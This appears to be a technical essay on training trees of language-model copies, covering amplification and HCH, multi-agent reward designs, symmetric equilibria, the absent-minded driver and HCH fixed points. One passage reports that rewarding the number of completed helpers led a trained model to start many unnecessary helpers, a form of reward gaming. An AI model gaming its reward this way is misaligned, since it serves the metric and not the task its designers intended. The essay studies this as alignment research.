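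Approval would give a helper the same incentives as outcome reward if the overseer always ranked the helper's possible answers by their effect on the final answer. An overseer who knew how the top copy would use the cost figure could do that here. But an overseer who sees only one helper's work can't always do it. Today's prices are better for one helper if the other uses them too but worse if the other uses future prices, so no fixed rating of the first helper's answer can be right in both cases.

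A fixed rating can still be useful. If the overseer always prefers today's prices, each helper does best to use them whatever the other does, so the bad equilibrium, in which both use future prices, disappears. If the overseer always prefers future prices, that equilibrium is the only one. Separate payoffs can therefore work better or worse than a common one, depending on which prices the overseer prefers.

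Hubinger mentions a way to get back to HCH. The human decides what to do before seeing the model's answer, then bases approval on how closely the answer matches that decision. This turns approval into a form of imitation. It also gives up the main attraction of approval, which is that people may recognise good ideas they would never have thought of.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues used imitation in all five of their toy tasks, with a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human. In each task, the model, X, received the facts of a problem, such as the links in a network, and answered questions about them.

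| Task | What X had to work out | Demonstrations of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| **Permutation powering** | Where an element ends up after many applications of a shuffle | 7,000 |
| **Sequential assignments** | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| **Union find** | The label of the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| **Shortest path** | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
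| **Wildcard search** | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

The algorithm could look up simple facts directly, such as whether two points were neighbours, and relied on X for everything else. For example, to find the first step on the shortest path between two points, it queried X for that step. It got a second candidate by querying X again or by picking a neighbour at random, then queried X about distances and kept the better candidate. The target for X's next round of training therefore depended on X's current answers.

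X was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system also lost a little accuracy at each extra level of difficulty, since one correct answer at that level required several correct answers from X. But these errors didn't build up enough to make training fail. Training started with problems of size 8 and moved to harder ones, up to size 64, each time X matched at least 85% of its targets.

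Amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training directly on correct answers, because the system had to produce its own targets. Each target took between three and ten calls to both X and the model that imitated the algorithm, but the designers didn't have to supply tens of millions of correct answers.

Nearly all of these questions have one correct answer, so a helper that matches its target also improves the final answer. The experiments therefore couldn't show what happens when a helper can do one without the other, as with the transit costs. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training X to maximise it, which would replace imitation with something closer to approval.

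### Recent systems that train only the top copy

The 2018 method uses the tree only to produce training data, but several recent systems keep the tree when the model is in use. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored a long prompt in a programming environment, where a model writes code to read parts of the prompt and call itself on them. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about a thousand runs by a larger model.

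The small model learned by imitating single turns by the top copy, so the helpers' answers received no score. The researchers reasoned that a helper's job is much like any other request to a language model, and that the hard part is learning to manage the helpers. The small model's scores rose by a median of 28% across four tests with long inputs.

Two of the same researchers continued this work with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, again trained only on the top copy's output, except when they managed the model with a different program, called Pi, and trained on the helpers' output as well. For their main model, RLM-27B, they trained individual calls on easier synthetic tasks with fake tools or fake helpers, so the payoff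 came from the synthetic task and no real helper shared it. RLM-27B beat the original model by an average of 26.9% on a set of hard tasks while using about half as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

If the helpers run on the same weights as the top copy, every update that improves the top copy's management also changes how the helpers answer, even when their answers are left out of training and nobody has scored them. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) avoids this by using fixed earlier versions of the model as helpers. The top copy treats their replies as facts about its environment, much like the chance nodes in the 2019 amplification diagram.

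The team froze the helpers for two reasons. The final score is a noisy guide to what each helper should change, because a helper can fail even when the final answer is correct, or do its job when the answer is wrong. The team also expected training all the copies together to be unstable. The top copy's payoff is the quality of the result plus two bonuses, one for starting helpers and one for helpers that finish their subtasks. Both bonuses shrink to zero during training.

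Only one copy learns during this training, so the copies are not playing a common-interest game. Two frozen helpers that prefer future prices will keep preferring them, but the top copy can still solve the problem if it learns to ask for today's prices.

### Recent systems that give every copy the same score

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run a small organisation. One copy acts as the CEO and can hire up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All the copies use the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. The collective reward for one attempt at a task by $n$ copies is

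$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n,$$

where $r_k$ is everything that copy $k$ earned during the attempt. For most tasks, training compares this total with the totals from other attempts at the same task. It then applies the result equally to everything that any copy wrote, without trying to work out who deserves the credit.

This is very nearly the common-interest game in the table. The designers also penalise an organisation for hiring too few specialists, and that penalty affects all its copies equally. Faulty tool calls are penalised too. The copies still have the same payoff if these penalties go into the total, but their payoffs differ slightly if each penalty applies only to the copy that made the mistake.

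The shared reward worked well enough to train up to nine copies together. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a test of olympiad-level proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% with eight specialists and 23.8% alone. Some of the benefit came from writing more. When Zarov and colleagues gave a single copy as many output tokens as the whole organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the average gain. This is good evidence that copies can learn from a common payoff, but the results don't measure how close they came to the team optimum.

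Agents can have a common payoff without a tree with a manager, or even shared weights. In *SPIRAL* (2026), several copies attempt a problem in parallel, and an aggregator, which may be the same model or a different one, combines their attempts. Only the final output earns a reward. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes agents with separate weights that work on one task for a single outcome reward. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) covers designs in which the roles share an outcome reward and either share one set of added weights or have a set each. When roles have separate weights, training can change one without directly changing the others, like the one-player deviations in the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium.

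Other designs add further rewards to the shared one. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) trains an organiser and its workers with a reward for a correct final answer and another for doing work in parallel. The organiser doesn't train on the text that workers send back, because it didn't write that text. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), notes that one early system with a shared reward did nothing directly to prevent free-riding. It also describes a system that adds credit for each agent's Shapley value, the average difference the agent makes across every order in which the agents could join the team. Agents that contribute different amounts then receive different payoffs.

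### Recent systems that score each copy's own work

The model in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) writes a solution to a programming problem, checks it, and tries to improve it. Training updates the model on all these steps, but each step has its own immediate reward. A solution is rewarded for being correct, and a check is rewarded if its verdict on the previous solution is right. A check that correctly rejects a solution without explaining the mistake can therefore get the full reward, even if the next attempt fails because it lacked that explanation. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) also defines a separate reward for each agent, whether the agents share weights or specialise.

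Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, came closer to the structure of HCH. They trained one model to fill every position in a tree, where any copy can call further copies up to a depth limit, and they updated the model on the output of all the copies. Let $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ be scores between 0 and 1 for how well the top copy and two helpers did their own tasks. In a two-level tree, their payoffs would be

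$$R_0 = s_0 + \lambda\,\frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}, \qquad R_1 = s_1, \qquad R_2 = s_2.$$

$\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for giving helpers tasks that they complete. The bonus uses the helpers' average score because rewarding the number of successes led the model to start many unnecessary helpers. The top copy's payoff depends partly on its helpers' success, but their payoffs don't depend on whether it succeeds. With $\lambda = 0.4$, if the first helper succeeds while the second helper and the top copy fail, the payoffs are 0.2 for the top copy, 1 for the first helper and 0 for the second.

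The source of the scores depends on the task. In a game about crafting items from ingredients, a program could check each copy's work exactly. For questions about long transcripts and for web research, another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged the helpers, so their payoff was a form of approval. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only for the transcripts and set $\lambda$ to zero in the other two settings, so there every copy was scored only on its own task.

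In the crafting game, they also compared these separate payoffs with a common one, training some versions of the model with a score for each copy's own task and others with the top copy's reward for every copy. For some versions, they also weighted each level of the tree equally in training, so that the many helpers didn't outweigh the top copy.

| | Each copy's own score | Top copy's reward for all |
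|---|---|---|
| **Levels weighted equally** | 89% success | 79% success |
| **No weighting** | 75% success | 61% success |

Separate payoffs did better in both cases after 100 training steps, probably because a helper could learn from making its own item correctly even when the top copy failed. The game suits separate payoffs unusually well because a program can check every item, and a correctly made item is usually one that the copy above needs. A language model's judgment of a piece of web research doesn't give the same assurance. Gandhi and colleagues made this comparison only in the game.

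## How does the choice of drawing change the equilibria?

Suppose the top copy asks one helper about the risks of the first transit design and another about the risks of the second. Each helper can write a full report or a short one. Two full reports allow a good comparison, worth 10, and two short ones allow a rougher comparison, worth 6. With one of each, the design with the full report looks riskier because its helper wrote more, and the comparison is worth 0. The top copy compares the reports in a fixed way, so only the helpers make choices.

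This format game works like the choice between today's prices and future prices, except that settling on the worse option does slightly less harm. The ways it can go wrong depend on which of the four drawings we use.

### Two helpers choosing a format

In the whole-policy drawing, a single decision-maker chooses both formats, so it compares the four combinations and picks two full reports. This is the only solution, and it is worth 10.

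In the team drawing, each helper takes the other's format as given. Two full reports are an equilibrium, and so are two short ones, since a helper who switched alone would lower the payoff from 6 to 0. In a third equilibrium, the helpers randomise. If the second helper writes in full with probability $q$, the first expects a payoff of $10q$ from a full report and $6(1-q)$ from a short one. These are equal at $q = 3/8$, so neither helper can gain by changing when both write in full with that probability. Their formats then differ about 47% of the time, and the expected payoff is only 3.75.

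The one-agent drawing gives 10 if the agent reconsiders its whole policy, but an agent that checks one decision at a time can get stuck wherever the team can. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an example in which someone chooses left or right twice and has forgotten the first choice by the time of the second. Going right both times is best, but if the plan is to go left both times, changing either choice alone wouldn't improve it. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can't get stuck this way, because its plan is optimal if no change to a single decision would improve it once the agent gets there. The agent in the one-agent drawing can get stuck because it lacks this memory, and much of this memory is missing in a tree of copies.

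In the shared-rule drawing, both helpers write in full with the same probability $p$, and each draws independently. The expected payoff is

$$10p^2 + 6(1-p)^2.$$

The payoff is lowest at $p = 3/8$, where it equals 3.75, and rises in both directions. It has local maxima of 10 at $p = 1$ and 6 at $p = 0$. Trying every value of $p$ would find the better one. Training that starts at $p = 0.3$ and makes only small improvements will end at $p = 0$, with both helpers writing short reports.

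### When the copies need to differ

The self-driving taxis that Emmons and colleagues describe have the opposite problem. They earn 2 if they take different groups of passengers and 1 if they both go for the same group. If each taxi goes to the home group with probability $p$, the expected payoff is

$$1 + 2p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 1.5. No shared rule does better as long as the taxis can't tell which of them is which.

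| Drawing | Format game | Taxi game |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole policy** | 10 | 2 |
| **One agent, reconsidering everything** | 10 | 2 |
| **One agent, checking one decision at a time** | 10, 6 or 3.75 | 2 or 1.5 |
| **Team** | 10, 6 or 3.75 | 2 or 1.5 |
| **Shared rule, without role labels** | 10 or 6 | 1.5 |

A designer who uses the whole-policy drawing for the format game will miss that the helpers could settle on short reports. If the designer uses the shared-rule drawing for the taxi game, they will conclude that 1.5 is the best anyone can do, even though a label such as "you are taxi 1" would make 2 possible. Each drawing is correct about the situation it describes, so the mistake is using one that doesn't match how the copies run.

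Emmons and colleagues also consider taxis with different permits, where the first can pick up only the work group and the second only the home group. The permits have the same effect as labels. From any starting point, the payoff rises as the first taxi becomes more likely to go to work and the second becomes less likely to, so even a search by small steps reaches a payoff of 2.

Designers can also have only some copies share a rule. In another example from the same paper, four robot butlers stand at the corners of a square, with a group of guests at each corner. Guests can reach the butler at their own corner and the two next to it, but not the one opposite. A group is worth 2 if it can get food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it can't get drink. When all four butlers share a rule, they do best by each holding food with probability about 0.41, for an expected total of about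 6.6. When only opposite butlers share a rule, one pair can hold food and the other drink, for a total of 8.

Sharing a rule doesn't always lower the payoff so much. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that earn 1 if they all choose action $a$, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses $b$ and the other nine choose $c$. Every other combination earns nothing. Without labels, the best attempt at the second pattern is for each robot to choose $b$ with probability one tenth and $c$ otherwise, which succeeds only 39% of the time. They do much better by all choosing $a$, which earns only slightly less than the team optimum.

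### Why a trained shared rule is an equilibrium

Both local maxima of the shared rule in the format game are also equilibria of the team drawing, as is the shared optimum in the taxi game. These are instances of a theorem by Emmons and colleagues, who proved that in any finite common-interest game, a locally optimal symmetric profile is a Nash equilibrium. Two players are interchangeable if some rearrangement of the players puts one in the other's place without changing the payoffs. A symmetric profile is locally optimal if no small change, made equally by interchangeable players, raises the common payoff. The theorem shows that in such a profile, no change of any size by one player raises it either.

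The proof supposes that the theorem is false and finds a contradiction. Let $n$ interchangeable copies follow a strategy $s$ with payoff $u(s)$, and suppose that one copy could raise the payoff by $g$ if it alone switched to some action $a$. Now let every copy choose $a$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follow $s$ as before. The new payoff is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\,u(s) + n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\,\bigl(u(s)+g\bigr) + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2.$$

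The first term covers the case where no copy switches, and the second covers the case where exactly one does. The result may be terrible when two or more switch, but this is so rare for small $\varepsilon$ that it hardly matters. The payoff rises by about $n\varepsilon g$, so a small change that all the copies make together is an improvement, which contradicts the assumption that $s$ was locally optimal.

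In the format game, the payoff at $p = 0.5$ is 4, and a helper who switched alone to full reports would raise it to 5, so $g = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both helpers move to $p = 0.55$ and the payoff rises to 4.24. The estimate $n\varepsilon g$ gives a gain of 0.2, and the remaining 0.04 comes from the cases where both helpers switch.

The converse of the theorem is false, since writing in full with probability 3/8 is an equilibrium of the format game but the worst shared rule available. Emmons and colleagues find the same in their taxi example when both groups are so large that each needs two taxis. If each taxi tosses a coin to choose a group, neither can gain by changing its choice alone, but both would gain if they became more likely to choose the same group.

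The theorem can apply even to a tree in which every copy receives a different question, because Emmons and colleagues treat each strategy as a complete plan for every situation a player might face. If every copy is equally likely to end up in any of those situations, the copies are interchangeable when the designer chooses the plan. They illustrate this with two robots that want a resource only one can use. Each robot privately values the resource at 6 (high need) or 4 (low need), with equal probability, and can be cautious or aggressive. If both are cautious, chance decides who gets the resource, and if both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best shared plan is to be cautious when the need is low, and aggressive with probability 1/6 when it is high. The expected payoff is about 5.04 (the paper prints 4.28, which seems to be an arithmetic slip). If the robots had labels, one named robot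 could be aggressive whenever its need was high while the other stayed cautious, which would raise the expected payoff to 5.25.

Small departures from the assumptions have limited effects. If each copy's payoff differs from the common one by at most $\varepsilon$, no copy can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing alone. This bound would apply to a system that rewards all its copies collectively but penalizes each one slightly for its own faulty tool calls.

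Suppose a team trains a shared model until it stops improving, then fine-tunes only the copy that fills one position. The theorem implies that this can't raise the common payoff if the model is at a local optimum, so the team would have to change at least two copies to do better. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one, since two short reports satisfy it just as well as two full ones.

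The result applies only approximately to neural networks, because the proof works only if each copy can move a little probability onto one action without changing anything else. Emmons and colleagues note that some distributions, such as the bell curve, don't allow this. A language model with limited capacity may not allow it either, since making one answer more likely can change its answers to other questions.

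### What happens when several copies change together

A Nash equilibrium can still be unstable when two players change strategy at once. Suppose both taxis choose by coin toss, and then one switches to choosing the home group with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. They now take different groups 52% of the time, so the payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52. Once one taxi favours the home group, the other does better by favouring the work group, and their probabilities can keep moving apart until the payoff reaches 2.

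It is much harder for the helpers to move away from two short reports. If both start writing in full 1% of the time, the payoff falls from 6 to about 5.88, because their reports mismatch about 2% of the time and they gain from two full reports only once in 10,000 runs.

Emmons and colleagues' second theorem is that, in a non-degenerate common-interest game, a locally optimal symmetric profile stays locally optimal when players can make different changes if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that nobody randomises. At a deterministic equilibrium, a player who changes alone normally loses an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, this outweighs any gain from two players changing together, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. At a mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent among the actions it uses, so a player who shifts between them alone loses nothing,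 and any gain from changing together means the profile is no longer locally optimal.

The non-degeneracy condition excludes cases in which those individual losses vanish. Suppose two players get 1 whenever either chooses $a$, slightly more than 1 if one chooses $b$ and the other $c$, and $-10$ if both choose $b$ or both choose $c$. Choosing $a$ together is deterministic and the best shared rule. But neither player loses anything by being the only one to switch from $a$, so they can do better if one drifts towards $b$ and the other towards $c$. For mixed equilibria, the condition requires that some combination of the other players' actions would give someone a reason to prefer one action in their mix over another.

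When copies settle on a coin toss because they can't tell each other apart, labels let them start to act differently, and further training by small steps can complete the separation. Labels don't help two helpers who have both settled on short reports, because that point is still a local maximum in the full space of policies, where each helper has its own probability. The whole-policy drawing lists only the outcome worth 10 because it assumes a search that finds the best policy, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. A designer who trains the whole policy on the final payoff can therefore get stuck at short reports too. Mixed optima aren't rare, at least in the random games that Emmons and colleagues simulated.

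### When improving one copy at a time is enough

Economists who study teams call a set of decision rules person-by-person optimal if no member can raise the team's payoff by changing only their own rule. In a common-interest game, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Roy Radner showed in 1962 that such rules are also optimal for the team if, leaving aside some technicalities, the payoff is smooth and concave in the members' actions. Concave means that averaging two joint plans gives a payoff at least as high as the average of their payoffs.

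The format game would satisfy these conditions if the helpers could choose any level of detail and the payoff changed gently. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two levels, and let the payoff be

$$x + y - x^2 - y^2 - (x-y)^2.$$

The first two terms reward detail, the next two penalise length, and the last penalises a mismatch between the two levels. If both levels start at 0 and the helpers take turns making their best change, the first moves to 0.25, the second to 0.375, and the first then to about 0.44. Both levels converge to 0.5, the team optimum, without the helpers having to coordinate.

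Smoothness matters as much as concavity. If the comparison is only as good as the less detailed report, the payoff is the smaller of $x$ and $y$, which is concave but has a kink wherever the two are equal. With both levels at 0.3, neither helper can raise the payoff alone, although both would do better at 1. Real reports could resemble either example. The original format game doesn't meet Radner's conditions because a report can only be full or short. Randomising doesn't add a middle option, since a helper who tosses a coin still writes either a full report or a short one.

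### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein are best known for an example with only one person. A driver sits in a bar, planning the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both ends up at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at an exit the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

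Without randomising, the driver has only two plans. Always exiting earns 0, and always continuing earns 1. But suppose the driver exits with probability $e$ at each intersection. The expected payoff is then

$$4e(1-e) + (1-e)^2,$$

which is highest at $e = 1/3$, where it equals 4/3. The driver gets home only by doing different things at two intersections that look identical, and independent randomisation is the only way to manage it.

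Deciding at random in the bar and then sticking to the decision wouldn't help, because it only mixes a plan worth 0 with a plan worth 1. Similarly, if identical taxis both follow one random number in the same way, they always go to the same place and earn 1, while separate coin tosses earn 1.5 on average. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out that randomising once in advance and randomising at each decision stop being equivalent when recall is imperfect.

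Piccione and Rubinstein also prove, crediting the result to Isbell, that randomising can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent is absent-minded. If each decision comes up at most once in a run, the payoff is linear in the probabilities used there, so the best choice is always a probability of 0 or 1. A shared decision can come up twice in a run, so the payoff can include squares and products of probabilities and may be highest somewhere between 0 and 1. Helpers in a tree of copies therefore sometimes need to randomise if they share a rule, but never if they have separate rules. A language model that always gives its most likely answer cannot randomise, and two such models in the taxi example would earn 1.

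In 1957, Isbell also suggested that an agent with imperfect recall could be an organisation whose members have the same interests but act at different moments on simple instructions. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argued that the paradox comes from how people model the decision. Gilboa's version has two agents, each equally likely to face the first intersection. If both plan to exit, the payoff is 0, and if both plan to continue, it is 1. If one plans to exit and the other to continue, they get home when the one who continues comes first, which happens half the time, so the expected payoff is 2.

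This is very close to the taxi game. The shared optimum, exiting with probability 1/3, is again a mixed equilibrium worth less than what two distinguishable agents could get. A small difference between the agents again helps. If one exits with probability $1/3 + d$ and the other with probability $1/3 - d$, the payoff rises from $4/3$ to $4/3 + 3d^2$. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) objected that the equilibrium worth 2 is impossible in the original problem. They are right about the driver, who is one person with one rule. For copies of a model, whether that equilibrium is possible depends on the prompt, because a label that distinguishes the copies is enough to turn the driver's problem into a game between two agents.

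### In the bar and on the road

Piccione and Rubinstein found the example paradoxical because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan while carrying it out. Suppose first that the driver can't randomise, so the best plan is to continue at every intersection. On reaching an intersection, the driver thinks there is an even chance that it is the second one. Exiting now is worth 2 on average and continuing is worth 1, so the driver wants to exit. But a driver who reasons this way would have exited at the first intersection, so this must be the first one, and it is better to continue, which brings the driver back to the original plan and the same reason to abandon it.

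Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. Under the best plan, the driver continues past the first exit two thirds of the time, so three out of every five visits to an intersection are to the first, and the driver gives probability 0.6 to being there. If the driver holds this belief fixed and chooses a new exit probability for this intersection and any later one, the best choice is 2/3, double the 1/3 in the original plan. The only exit probability such a driver would not want to revise is 5/9. Its expected payoff, judged from the bar, is about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for the best plan.

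Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the two stages differ but there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection can decide only what to do there, and must take behaviour at the other intersection as given. Suppose it is to exit with probability 1/3. Exiting now then earns

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6,$$

and continuing earns

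$$0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1\right) + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6.$$

The driver is indifferent and so has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that every optimal plan passes this test, which they called modified multiself consistency. But a plan can pass without being optimal, as two short reports show.

The figure of 1.6 is still odd, because the driver expects 4/3 in the bar but 1.6 on reaching an intersection, even though reaching one was certain. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, describes a passenger whose probabilities also change without any new information. In a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asked why the driver shouldn't simply remember or recompute the plan from the bar and follow it. A commenter, pengvado, gave what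 seems to be the clearest explanation of the larger figure. A trip that reaches both intersections contains two decisions but has only one payoff, so an average over decisions counts that payoff twice.

Designers of multi-copy systems could make this mistake without noticing if they score a rule by averaging the final payoff over every call to the model rather than over every run, which gives more weight to runs with more calls. For the driver, this score is highest at an exit probability of about 0.47, which earns 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33. The loss is small here but could be larger in other problems.

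Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that Aumann and colleagues had found the only correct way to reason. They asked why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances may come up again. For trained copies, exiting with probability 1/3 is the best rule retraining could produce, and editing one copy's action can't improve on it. The 5/9 calculation is like replacing the model partway through a run, when some calls may already have used the old version. All three changes are possible, and a designer who knows which one is happening faces no paradox.

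The reply also distinguishes sharing information from giving orders. An officer who can see the battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery, but can still tell them to fire. Similarly, a top copy that can't explain to each helper what the other is doing can still write "report in full" in both questions.

### How hard it is to find the best rule

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns these two ways of considering a change into two kinds of equilibrium. Both consider changes to one situation at a time, where a situation is the set of all decisions that the agent can't tell apart from one another. In an EDT equilibrium, named after evidential decision theory, the agent can't gain by changing what it does every time a situation occurs. In a CDT equilibrium, named after causal decision theory, it can't gain by changing what it does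 on one occasion while everything else stays the same. For a single agent, every optimal rule is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium.

The converse of each statement is false. For example, suppose a driver earns 6 for passing two exits and leaving at the third, and nothing otherwise. Always exiting is a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who continues once will leave at the second exit and still earn nothing. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because a driver who tossed a coin at every exit would earn 0.75 on average.

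In the format game, labels can make a worse outcome an equilibrium, even though they make the optimum possible in the taxi game. Without labels, the two helpers are in the same situation, so a change of rule applies to both. Two short reports are then not an EDT equilibrium, because switching the rule to full reports raises the payoff from 6 to 10. With labels, the helpers are in different situations, and changing helper 1's rule doesn't change helper 2's, so two short reports become an EDT equilibrium. A copy might still reason that a differently labelled copy will think as it does, but Tewolde and colleagues' definition doesn't include that reasoning.

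There is no limit to how much worse such a trap can be than the best outcome. Tewolde and colleagues show this with a single forgetful agent and with a team whose payoff table has the same form. Two short reports, worth 6, would still be an equilibrium if the value of two full reports rose from 10 to a million.

They also collected and extended results on how long a computer might need to find each kind of solution for a single agent with imperfect recall.

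| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| **Deciding whether any rule reaches a target payoff** | NP-complete approximately, $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete exactly |
| **Finding an EDT equilibrium** | PLS-complete, if each decision has a limited number of actions |
| **Finding a CDT equilibrium** | CLS-complete |

NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them. The class $\exists\mathbb{R}$ covers problems of deciding whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers, and is probably harder still. PLS and CLS cover problems that repeated local improvement will eventually solve, though it may take a very long time. The two equilibrium results in the table are for very precise solutions. With moderate precision, a computer can quickly find a CDT equilibrium, and also an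 EDT equilibrium if the number of actions is limited. But finding the optimum stays NP-hard even when the answer may be off by a fixed fraction of the payoff range.

The hardness comes from the missing memory. An agent with perfect recall can find its best plan in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the decision tree. Without it, the problem is NP-hard even for an agent with a single kind of decision, which comes up at most twice in a run and involves no outside chance. That is barely more complicated than the absent-minded driver, except that the number of possible actions is large. (With an opponent, even deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is harder than this.)

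CDT equilibria are also the points where no small change to a rule gives a first-order improvement, so they are where gradient training can stop. Calling a tree of copies one agent doesn't seem to make its best joint rule any easier to find. The one-agent and whole-policy drawings set the right target, but computers can reliably find only the weaker solutions, which include two short reports.

These results describe the worst case, and a particular tree may be much easier. Tewolde and colleagues give a method whose running time grows very rapidly only with the total number of actions. If a designer limits the helpers to a few choices, such as which format or whose prices to use, a computer could find the best joint rule even for a large tree. When the helpers can write any text, the number of actions is far too large for this method.

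## Can HCH have more than one consistent set of answers?

The definition of HCH doesn't mention a payoff. It requires only that the answers fit together. Let $f(q)$ be the machine's answer to a question $q$, and let $H(q, f)$ be what Hugh writes when he receives $q$ and can consult $f$. HCH is then a table of answers, $f$, such that

$$f(q) = H(q, f) \quad \text{for every question } q.$$

This is the earlier equation $M = \mathrm{Amp}(M)$, written out one question at a time. A table that satisfies it is a fixed point of HCH, because Hugh reproduces the table when he uses it to answer every question. The equation does not guarantee that there is only one fixed point. For example, if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, then $H(q, f) = f(q)$ and every possible table is a fixed point.

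The equation can also have no solution. Suppose Hugh answers some yes-or-no question by asking the machine that same question and writing the opposite of its reply. Then neither "yes" nor "no" is consistent. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes this problem for a program that asks an oracle what the program itself will return, then returns the opposite. The paper solves it by letting the oracle answer at random. If the oracle predicts each result half the time, the program returns each result half the time, and the oracle is right about the probabilities.

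The same solution works for a contrary Hugh if $f(q)$ can be a probability distribution over answers. If the lists of questions and answers are finite and Hugh can ask only a limited number of times, his probabilities of writing each answer vary smoothly with the probabilities in the table, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution. When random answers are allowed, the usual problem is that there are too many solutions.

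### When there is only one solution

In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, Kennaway, who had asked where the tree stops, suggested that Hugh ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than the one he received, in some order that can't go down forever. For example, every question could have a whole-number level. Hugh would answer level 0 questions without the machine, and for a question at level $n$ he would ask the machine only questions at lower levels.

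HCH then has exactly one solution. Suppose two tables, $f$ and $g$, both satisfy the equation. They agree at level 0, because Hugh answers those questions without looking at either table. Now suppose they agree at every level below $n$, and Hugh receives a question at level $n$. He chooses his first subquestion before consulting the table, so it is the same for both. It is at a lower level, so both tables give the same reply. His next subquestion is therefore the same too, and so on until he writes the same answer. So the tables agree at level $n$, and by induction at every level. We can also build the solution by working upwards from level 0.

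At least three of the toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used have levels like these. To find the result of applying a shuffle 63 times, the algorithm asks for the result of applying it 31 times, then 15, 7, 3 and finally 1. In the wildcard task, each subquestion fills one of at most six gaps in a pattern, and in the assignments task, each variable depends only on variables defined before it. The bottom level consists of simple facts that the algorithm can look up, such as where a single shuffle sends an element.

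The only consistent answer can still be wrong. If Hugh believes that 3 × 5019 is 15,075 instead of 15,057, the only consistent answer to 351 × 5019 is 1,763,469, which is 1,800 too high. Kennaway also doubted that the rule gained much, since the tree would only return what Hugh would have said without help, though perhaps faster. That would be true if Hugh had unlimited time and paper, but he can't spend three million years on a question.

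It is less clear that Hugh can always find smaller questions. In the comments on his post *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger suggested that in theory a human could do this for any claim a computer could settle. One way would be for each copy to carry out a single step of a program that is known to finish, then pass the rest on. The level is then the number of steps left.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people won't manage this in practice, because outside simple algorithmic problems it often isn't clear which question is simpler. The transit question supports Shah's view. How much disruption a shorter journey is worth depends on what residents value, and a copy asked what they value might reasonably ask how much disruption they would put up with.

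### A loop that returns 150

Shah gave a small example of what can go wrong. The top copy receives "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 3, and asks a middle copy "What is 2 * 100?" with a budget of 2. The middle copy asks a bottom copy "What is 100 + 100?" with a budget of 1. The bottom copy can't ask anyone, so it guesses 150, and the other two pass that answer back.

Take the budgets away, and let $a$ be the answer to "100 + 100" and $b$ the answer to "2 * 100". The copies' behaviour gives two equations:

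$$a = b, \qquad b = a.$$

The correct answer, 200, satisfies the consistency conditions, but so do 150 and minus 7. Adding 100 and 100 is easy, but the example stands for harder questions that each copy finds easier to reword than to answer, so no copy does the work.

With budgets, the machine's answer depends on the question and on how much budget is left. The budget falls with every call, so it can serve as the level, and there is only one solution. But that solution is whatever the bottom copy, which has no budget left, guesses. Shah pointed out that a larger budget doesn't help if the copies keep splitting the question in the same way, so a budget of three million still gives 150. The answer might also keep changing as the budget grows. If the bottom copy guesses 150 for the sum but 200 for the product, the top answer is 150 for every odd budget and 200 for every even one.

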